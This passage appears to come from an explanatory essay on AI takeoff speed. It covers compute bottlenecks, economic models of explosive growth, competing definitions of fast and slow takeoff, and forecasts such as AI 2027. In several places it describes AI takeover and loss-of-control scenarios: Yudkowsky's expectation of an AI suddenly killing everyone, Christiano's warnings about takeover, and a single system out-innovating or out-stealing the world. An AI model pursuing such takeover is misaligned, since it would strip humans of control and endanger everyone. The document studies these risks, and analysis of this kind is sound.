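Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, so changes in how the companies combined the two should show how easily one can replace the other. They took staff numbers from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental prices. For experimental compute, they had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

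They ran the analysis in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the hundredfold increase in researchers in the example above would multiply research effort by about 35. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase research effort.

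The two versions give different answers because one measures computing by raw power and the other by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. In both, the companies' spending shifted from staff towards computing. Raw computing power had become cheaper, so in the first version the companies appear to have replaced an expensive input with a cheap one. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the second version, the companies therefore spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace it with staff.

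The data cannot show which unit is right. The version with raw computing power uses better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should leave σ unchanged. Instead, σ falls to about zero. The estimate from that version also depends on the period covered and how compute prices are calculated. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, and with a different price calculation it is 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

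The version with frontier experiments has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu assume research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has varied. It also means they use training compute to predict a quantity they calculated from training compute, so the fact that this version explains 98 per cent of the variation is weak evidence for it.

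The ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. An error in the ratio would not bias σ if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its teams get, and that varying AI labour instead of human labour would save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute are complements, doubling either alone should help little, and doubling both should help much more than the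 two separate gains combined.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

People who expect a software explosion reply that thinking can reduce the need for experiments. AI researchers could discard weak ideas before testing them, design each test more carefully, and try ideas on small models first. If a run using a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run accurately predicts the larger run's result, the laboratory can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one frontier run.

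In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage of this kind gives a one-time gain and leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. The reply works only if AI systems keep getting better at learning from small runs. More efficient algorithms alone do not solve the problem either, because they raise effective compute for experiments and for the frontier model by the same factor, so the laboratory can still run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before.

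Some improvements may also be invisible in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. After that, further discoveries are useless until the laboratory has more training compute, so even a perfect choice of experiments would not help.

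Research may also be hard to divide among many workers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this objection to the usual test for an explosion. The research inputs in that test grew over years, so each experiment could build on earlier ones. A million AI researchers who all started on the same day would still have to wait for one another's results.

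Researchers agree less about data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, but AI systems might help produce the exercises used in later training. Ho and colleagues argue instead that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn as much from less data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

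AI systems could also run out of things they are good at improving. For example, code that uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until the parts it cannot improve limit further progress.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The discussion so far has held the number and quality of chips fixed. Davidson's research group, Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI systems improve.

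| Loop | What each round has to wait for | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs on existing chips | One AI company could be enough |
| Chip design | Testing a design, manufacturing it and installing the new chips | Chip designers and manufacturers as well |
| Chip production | Building factories, machinery and power stations | Much of industry, in several countries |

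The software loop could be the fastest. Eth and Davidson think the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. It is also the loop most vulnerable to a shortage of compute for experiments.

The two hardware loops start more slowly because factories take years to build. They also require cooperation between many firms, which makes it harder for one company to pull ahead unnoticed. But they supply the experimental compute that the software loop may lack. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers did not quite double research effort. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, research effort rises about 18-fold.

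According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in about two years. If a laboratory's computing power grew as fast, its research effort could grow at that rate even if experiments and researchers were perfect complements. A compute bottleneck would then still allow very fast progress, as long as funding for chips continued.

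### When the economy joins the loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe loops in which more capable AI raises economic output, and part of that output is spent on computing power and data that improve AI further. Such a loop can work for a single firm or a whole economy, even if AI systems do no research. However, revenue may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) gave this discussion its usual framework. They divide production and research into tasks and treat AI as a continuation of the long process of automating them. If the tasks are complements and one essential task stays slow, it limits total output however productive the others become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that growth can still explode in this framework if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

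Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain what full automation would change. An economy can reinvest its output in more machines, but it cannot manufacture more people. If AI could do people's work, it could build workers too. Let X stand for everything the economy can build, including AI workers, and let output be AX, where A is the level of technology. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, then

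dX/dt = sAX

With constant technology, growth is exponential. But a larger economy does more research, so suppose that A rises as X^ε, where ε is some positive number. The equation becomes

dX/dt = sX^(1+ε)

This is the growth equation with an exponent above 1, so growth is hyperbolic. The version above assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output when technology is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu show that hyperbolic growth does not strictly require this. If output rose only as AX^0.9, an ε of 0.2 would still give an exponent of 1.1. They find that this type of model also describes both pre-industrial growth and recent steady growth relatively well, although they concede that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get. Explosive growth requires AI to replace human labour well enough across the economy, and one task that still needs people could be enough to prevent it.

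Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds investment decisions. Computing power and better algorithms automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on chips and research. Growth keeps accelerating if each round of spending automates enough work to pay for a larger one. That depends on how much computing power it would take to automate the remaining tasks, which nobody has measured. People who expect progress to depend on robots, regulators or customers can object that computing power alone would not automate those tasks.

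*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. Suppose that 1 per cent better software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips speed up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. Neither sector would accelerate alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates when the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop through investment are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

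In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is demanding, because economists mainly disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Ord's result about generation times is also a reason not to take the simulated infinity literally, since a minimum delay in the essential loops would prevent it.

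### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti use *weak links* to mean essential tasks whose scarcity limits the whole economy. If AI made tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive, with everything else unchanged, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with a σ of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. Infinite productivity in cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise it by 50 per cent. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is less than 20 per cent, but with a σ of 0.75 output more than triples.

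These calculations leave out the wider loops, in which unlimited software would also help engineers design better robots and chips. Jones and Tonetti include such effects in a second model, where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

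Both simulations use a σ of 0.3. Their results differ enormously because they assume different rates of machine improvement, so strong complementarity between tasks doesn't rule out explosive growth within decades. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could make some dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single one.

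The historical figures behind the simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimate how many tasks machines took over each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call heroic. From this they calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. The paper is also a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change.

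*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog reply to Jones and Tonetti, attributes at least part of the disagreement to the timing of automation. It expects automation to come earlier, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to them. If AI and robots could do every essential task by the late 2030s, no weak links would remain, and a low σ would no longer prevent explosive growth.

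### Rules and slow adoption

A task can also remain a weak link after machines can do it. A law may require a human doctor, a town may refuse a data centre, and a firm may take years to reorganise its work. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

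These obstacles affect some loops more than others. Refusing permission for data centres slows every loop that needs more chips, and slow adoption by customers reduces the revenue that pays for those chips. Neither directly stops a company from using the chips it already has to improve its software. The survey is therefore some evidence against rapid growth in the whole economy, but it provides little information about what happens inside an AI laboratory.

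### What each bottleneck predicts

One test of the compute bottleneck is how a laboratory divides its research budget. As AI labour gets cheaper, the share spent on experiments should grow if researchers and experiments are complements, while the share spent on running AI researchers should grow if they are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This is consistent with substitutes, but the share would also rise when AI first became good enough to replace some human work. The growth would be strong evidence only if it continued after that.

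The other claims predict different observations, some of them inside the laboratories, where METR has already looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic.

| Claimed bottleneck | What to expect if it binds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | Teams given more AI labour but no more chips hardly speed up | Small runs keep replacing large ones without loss of accuracy |
| Training compute | Gains from new algorithms shrink while training runs stay the same size | Capability keeps rising at the same pace on fixed compute |
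| Data | Progress slows where AI cannot generate and check its own exercises | Progress is equally fast in fields with few data |
| Human judgement | Researchers spend more of their time choosing projects, and output rises little | Projects chosen by AI succeed as often as those chosen by people |
| Essential economic tasks | Prices fall for what AI does, and spending shifts to the work it cannot do | Spending shifts towards AI while growth accelerates |
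| Regulation | Places with looser rules build and grow much faster | Growth is equally slow where the rules are loose |
| Slow adoption | New firms built around AI outgrow established ones | New firms with the same AI gain no advantage |

GDP is a poor guide to whether weak links will last. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on private business, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 per cent of them permanently. Their simulation based on the computer industry is much easier to refute. If US growth is still around 2 per cent in 2030, machines are not yet having the effect across the economy that this simulation predicts.

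## How takeoff speed is defined and argued

A two-year bottleneck leads to a very different takeoff from a thirty-year one. But two forecasters who agree about every bottleneck can still disagree about whether a takeoff is fast or slow, because they measure different periods. One may measure how long a machine takes to go from human level to superintelligence, while another measures how long the world economy takes to double.

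### Four ways to time a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when a machine becomes radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter, lists his three classes: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The classes are hard to apply because AI systems do not reach human level at everything at once. If a machine outdid every mathematician years before it could run a shop, observers would disagree about when takeoff began.

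Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who heads the Alignment Research Center, avoided that problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins, since otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy.

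Tom Davidson measures takeoff by how much work AI could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his 2023 forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Bostrom's takeoff period would have barely begun by the end of those three years. Davidson forecasts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

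The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the automation of AI research. Its first milestones are an automated coder, which can do all the programming at an AI laboratory, and a superhuman AI researcher, which can also take over the research. The later milestones are AI that outperforms top experts at all white-collar work and, finally, superintelligence.

A hypothetical timeline shows how much these measures can differ. At the start of 2030, AI can do a fifth of all work by value. In October 2035, a laboratory builds an automated coder. By January 2036, its systems can do every job and match people in general intelligence, and in July 2036 they become superintelligent. World output grows 5 per cent a year until the end of 2035, then 30 per cent in 2036 and 120 per cent in 2037.

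| Whose measure | What it picks out in this history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Six months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano | A one-year doubling of output with no four-year doubling before it | Fast |
| Davidson | Six years from a fifth of all work to all of it | Twice as long as he forecast |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months from automated coder to superintelligence | About as fast as *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario |

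If businesses had adopted early AI more eagerly, and output had grown 20 per cent a year from 2032 to 2035, it would have doubled over those four years. The takeoff would then count as slow on Christiano's test, even though AI systems would have had the same capabilities on every date.

### What the economic test can miss

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, worked with the research group AI Impacts to check whether the world economy had ever sped up as abruptly as a fast takeoff requires. For each doubling of world output, he asked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

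He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, and had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years. The 300 years after 1300 come close, but part of that growth was a recovery from a decline over the previous two centuries. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception. A fast takeoff would therefore have precedents, but only from periods for which estimates of output are mostly guesswork.

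Under this test, a slow takeoff can still be very abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1 per cent as much as people did. Total output roughly doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would make it a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

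If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people. Total output has risen by only about 50 per cent over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The boundary between slow and fast is near a yearly tripling, which takes AI output from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. Most people would find a takeoff near that boundary sudden, whether it counted as slow or fast.

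Yudkowsky objects that the test does not fit the scenario he expects. Christiano had portrayed believers in fast takeoff as predicting that growth would leap from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. World output would then never double within a year, so the test would have nothing to classify. Kokotajlo has argued similarly that people could lose control of AI well before economic growth accelerates. An economic test can reasonably settle a disagreement about the economy, but its result could come too late for anyone worried about control.

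### Smooth curves can be steep

The speed of a takeoff and its continuity are separate matters. A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through the intermediate levels of capability, and discontinuous if it skips some of them. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that a continuous takeoff can eventually become very fast. It gives the example of Christiano, who predicted a "slow takeoff" with hyperbolic growth and thought an intelligence explosion very likely.

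In Davidson's forecast, the share of jobs that AI can do rises without a sudden jump, by a little over two percentage points a month on average, which is enough to cover four-fifths of the economy in three years. Astral Codex Ten compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

In simplified form, Davidson's method divides a distance by a speed to get the length of a takeoff. The distance is how many times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to train an AI that can do every job than one that can do a fifth of them. The speed is how quickly effective compute grows. If the distance is 10,000 times and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI's own contribution raises that growth to thirtyfold a year, the takeoff lasts about two years and eight months. The distance is the weakest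 input, because nobody has trained a system that can do every job. Researchers at Epoch AI coded the full model for Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* and built an online playground for it.

A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow. For example, one discovery might raise AI overnight from the level of a mouse to that of an average person, and engineers might then need thirty years to improve it further.

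Whether progress looks like a jump may also depend on how often people observe it. If a laboratory's internal systems improve every week but it releases a model only once a year, its staff see gradual improvement while the public sees large jumps.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* gives the formula he used:

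rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with that effort. As the guide notes, the formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change around human-level intelligence.

Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, human-level AI would attract interest and investment. Later the system would reach the *crossover*, his term for the point beyond which its own work contributes more to its improvement than outsiders' work does. Every gain in intelligence would then increase the effort available for the next.

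Bostrom's formula doesn't determine the speed of takeoff until someone measures recalcitrance, as the growth equation shows. If optimisation power is proportional to capability A after the crossover, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance is instead proportional to the square root of A, the returns exponent is 0.5 and growth is slower than exponential. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of A, the exponent is 1.5 and capability goes to infinity in finite time.

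He gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. A human-level AI could read the whole internet and quickly learn what civilisation knows. A project could buy much more hardware as soon as its software worked. And an AI might be missing only one key insight, so finding it would make an enormous difference.

The guide's discussion raises a good objection to the first two reasons. An AI that can read quickly would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and a project that benefits from more hardware would already have bought a lot of it. This has turned out to be right for reading, since developers trained language models that were still far below human level on vast amounts of internet text. Such gains can also happen only once, so they might produce a jump but could not sustain an explosion. A defender can answer that an AI might be unable to use these resources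 until it reaches some threshold, but then needs to explain why there is a threshold.

The guide also estimates how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. The improvement saves 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google's next improvements arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. For Google to reach the crossover, its products would have to help with nearly everything its employees do. AI systems that write code and run experiments are much closer to this than a search engine is, although people may still contribute most of the ideas.

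The claim that investment will speed up progress also needs evidence. The guide looks at renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but the trends in several measures of technical progress hardly changed. This is a quick look at one field, and progress may respond to funding after a long delay, but it suggests that a surge of interest in human-level AI might have less effect than Bostrom expected.

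### Why there might be a jump

Supporters of a sudden jump often point to human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. If a fairly small change in brains made such a large difference, a fairly small change in an AI system might do the same. The researcher Nate Soares expects something similar for AI and calls it a "sharp left turn". According to AISafety.info, he means that an AI system quickly learns to apply its abilities in many new domains, much as humans turned out to be capable of physics and software engineering even though natural selection never trained them for either.

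This jump would not require AI systems to improve themselves. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky, who became known for arguing for recursive self-improvement, now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce a big enough jump before self-improvement gets going.

One reply to the comparison with apes is that natural selection favored survival and reproduction, so an ape gained little from being slightly better at engineering. AI companies test their systems for useful abilities and profit from small improvements, so they are likely to find and sell the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Another reply is that humans with modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and built up their knowledge over many generations. This reply is weaker for AI, because machines could share what they learn immediately. The comparison makes a jump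 conceivable, but it rests on a single case that arose under different conditions from those in an AI laboratory.

Bostrom also argues that AI progress could be held up by one missing insight. If programmers have everything they need for human-level AI except one idea, their AI may go from well below human level to well above it when they find that idea. This argument doesn't rely on an analogy with evolution. The guide replies that such jumps seem to happen rarely on a large scale, and that someone could make the same argument about any unfinished technology. The argument would be more convincing if its supporters could say what kind of idea is missing, or name an ability that today's AI systems completely lack and that would make their other abilities much more valuable.

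Bostrom also explained how steady progress could produce a visible jump. Suppose a system tries two methods on each problem and uses the better result. The first method scores 50 and gains half a point a year. The second scores 5 and doubles every year. Over three years the system's score rises from 50 to 51.5, and in the fourth year it jumps to 80 because the second method has overtaken the first. Anyone who had tested the methods separately would have predicted the jump, which is a reason to measure the parts of an AI system as well as its overall performance.

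### Why change might be gradual

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI has already transformed. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the weaker AI first. Economic growth with the weaker AI would be almost as fast as with the incredibly intelligent one, and military capabilities almost as great. Christiano thought the weaker AI would probably come years before the incredibly intelligent one, not months or decades.

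If the worse versions are profitable, many competitors will look for them, which leaves fewer large improvements for anyone to find in one step. Whether one project could still pull far ahead is a separate dispute. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. Unlike his opponents, he expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

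However, a slightly worse system can be much less useful. An AI system that ruins one research project in a hundred could run a laboratory's experiments with occasional checks, but one that ruins half might need so much supervision that it saves no time. So a small improvement in reliability could turn an AI system from an assistant into a replacement for human researchers.

The argument also depends on people having time to use the weaker systems. Firms took years to reorganise their work around earlier technologies. If AI goes from slightly worse to incredibly intelligent in six months, the weaker version will exist, as Christiano says, but hardly anyone will have adopted it. His prediction about world output would then fail even though his argument for continuity held.

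Past technologies offer another way to judge how likely a jump is. In a separate study, AI Impacts examined dozens of technological trends for sudden advances that would have taken decades or centuries at the earlier pace. Large jumps were uncommon but did occur. Nuclear weapons, the best-known case, abruptly made bombs thousands of times more powerful for their weight. The researchers looked partly at cases that people had suggested as jumps, so jumps are probably even rarer among technologies in general.

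This is good evidence that most technologies improve continuously, but it is weak evidence of how fast they will improve, because people did all the research behind those trends. If AI takes over the research, progress that would have taken forty years might take one, with no more jumps than before.

In an online exchange with a critic, Christiano gave a probability of about 30 per cent to a takeoff that would count as fast by his own test, and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected.

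### Turning speed-ups into dates

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in April 2025, describes a fast takeoff in detail. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents substantially boost AI research in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and it becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029. The team presented this as a fast case, roughly at the 80th percentile. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and other members of the team had later medians.

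The takeoff dates come from a calculation with three main inputs. The forecaster lists the milestones, then estimates how many years human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help and how many times faster progress is with AI at each milestone. Dividing the years by the speed-up gives the time each step takes. The speed-up grows during each step, so the later part goes faster.

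The following example uses invented numbers, and assumes that the speed-up rises by the same percentage for each unit of progress.

| Step | Years at the human pace | Speed-up at start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 20 | 5.2 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts at all white-collar work | 10 | 20 to 100 | 3.0 months |
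| From there to superintelligence | 30 | 100 to 1,000 | 1.4 months |

The forecast fits 44 years of human research into less than ten months. The first step takes more than half of that time, although it requires the least research. If the last step is twice as hard as assumed and needs 60 years of human research, superintelligence arrives only six weeks later. If the automated coder initially speeds up progress twofold instead of fivefold, superintelligence arrives about four months later. People who doubt the forecast because they think superintelligence must be very hard to build are therefore questioning the input that has the least effect on the arrival date.

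The calculation is much more sensitive to bottlenecks. If a shortage of computing power for experiments kept the speed-up from ever exceeding 10, the same 44 years of research would take about four and a half years. The short final steps depend entirely on a speed-up of several hundred, which is far beyond anything anyone has observed.

The best-known critique of the *AI 2027* forecasts, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, concerns when the takeoff begins. To estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one version of the team's model extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite period. If the first takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI systems can do one-minute or one-day tasks at the start. titotal objected that the shape of the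 curve therefore largely determined the result, and that the team had given too little reason for choosing it.

The team's reason was that going from one-year to two-year projects probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, so later doublings may well be easier. That supports some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the figure should be 10 per cent or that the pattern would continue forever. The critique has little bearing on the takeoff calculation itself.

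In their 2025 simulation of a software-driven explosion, Davidson and Houlden used ranges instead of single estimates for how much progress speeds up when AI first automates all AI research, how quickly returns to further research diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of fixed hardware. They estimated that such an explosion would have a chance of about 60 per cent of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, with improvements in both chips and software.

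These forecasts assume that AI has already automated AI research, and they do not estimate when that will happen. The simulation cannot be more reliable than its input ranges, and the range for diminishing returns is based on the limited record of past software research described earlier, so the percentages are best read as a careful summary of what the two researchers believe.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for independent researchers to stress-test influential takeoff models of this kind by challenging their core assumptions, varying the inputs openly and comparing predictions with outcomes. The example above suggests starting with the maximum speed-up, because changing it moves the date by years, while most other changes move it by weeks or months.

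### How views moved in 2026

Christiano, for years the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, gave much more alarming forecasts in late 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He described a reasonable chance of systems that would be much better than humans at almost everything and that people could hardly compete with or control.

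He gave two recent reasons, which *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes at length. The first was how well AI systems had begun to do on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the second was evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months. But he also said that progress had been "way faster" than he anticipated even a year earlier, before either piece of evidence existed.

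In the second of three public lectures that month, Christiano argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than the field had seen in the previous decade (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and faces more compute bottlenecks, but said it attracts more investment because automating AI research is a major goal of the leading companies.

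The difference he granted matters because a computer can check a proof quickly and with little computation, so mathematics largely avoids the shortage of computing power for experiments that may hold back AI research. The precedent shows that AI can transform a research field within months, but mathematics is close to the best case for progress by thinking alone.

Christiano's timeline has changed more clearly than his account of how a takeoff works. He still expects AI progress to accelerate continuously as AI contributes increasingly to its own development, rather than to leap ahead after one missing insight. According to the commentary on the podcast, the world he describes is, apart from the timing, close to what he might have described in 2016.

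The new timeline makes a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition more likely. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period, and it could not do so within a year or two at near its present growth rate. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled in a single year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The takeoff would count as slow only if the economy took several years to respond, so that output doubled over four years before it doubled in one.

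*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a transcript of the lectures with an introduction by the interviewer Rob Wiblin, includes Christiano's statement that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He added that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events yields a probability, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His change of mind is some evidence, since he had argued for gradual change for years and had no obvious reason to abandon a position he was known for. However, this evidence is not independent of the reports that changed his mind.

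Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also drew on the same reports. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. She wrote that simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result depends heavily on the condition, because a laboratory that doubles its pace by automating its programming will continue at twice the old speed unless the next improvement raises the pace again.

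Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that automating AI research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. His date for superintelligence depends partly on that claim. He used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the economists of explosive growth discussed earlier, was less convinced. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a software-driven explosion a probability of 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. These figures cannot be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent, because they account for the chance that AI does not automate AI research in time.

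Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected AI systems' remaining weaknesses, such as the amount of data they need to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly afterwards. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. His main doubt was whether AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data could keep improving themselves by many factors of ten before progress stalled. That doubt could prove justified even if AI systems take over all AI research in 2027.

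## Who or what brings the change about

Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about what AI systems could achieve inside a company with a fixed stock of chips. Other forecasters expect the change to come from a single machine that becomes more capable than its makers, from the world economy as a whole, from copies of human minds, or from people with computers connected to their brains. The choice of agent limits how fast the change can happen, who has power afterwards, and what outsiders could notice while it happens.

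### One system against the world

In the most extreme forecast, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI system's software. The improved system helps the team find several more, until it is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Luke Muehlhauser quotes this description from *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by Robin Hanson, who doubts that it will happen. Advocates and skeptics both call the scenario "foom". Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, expected it to take weeks or hours.

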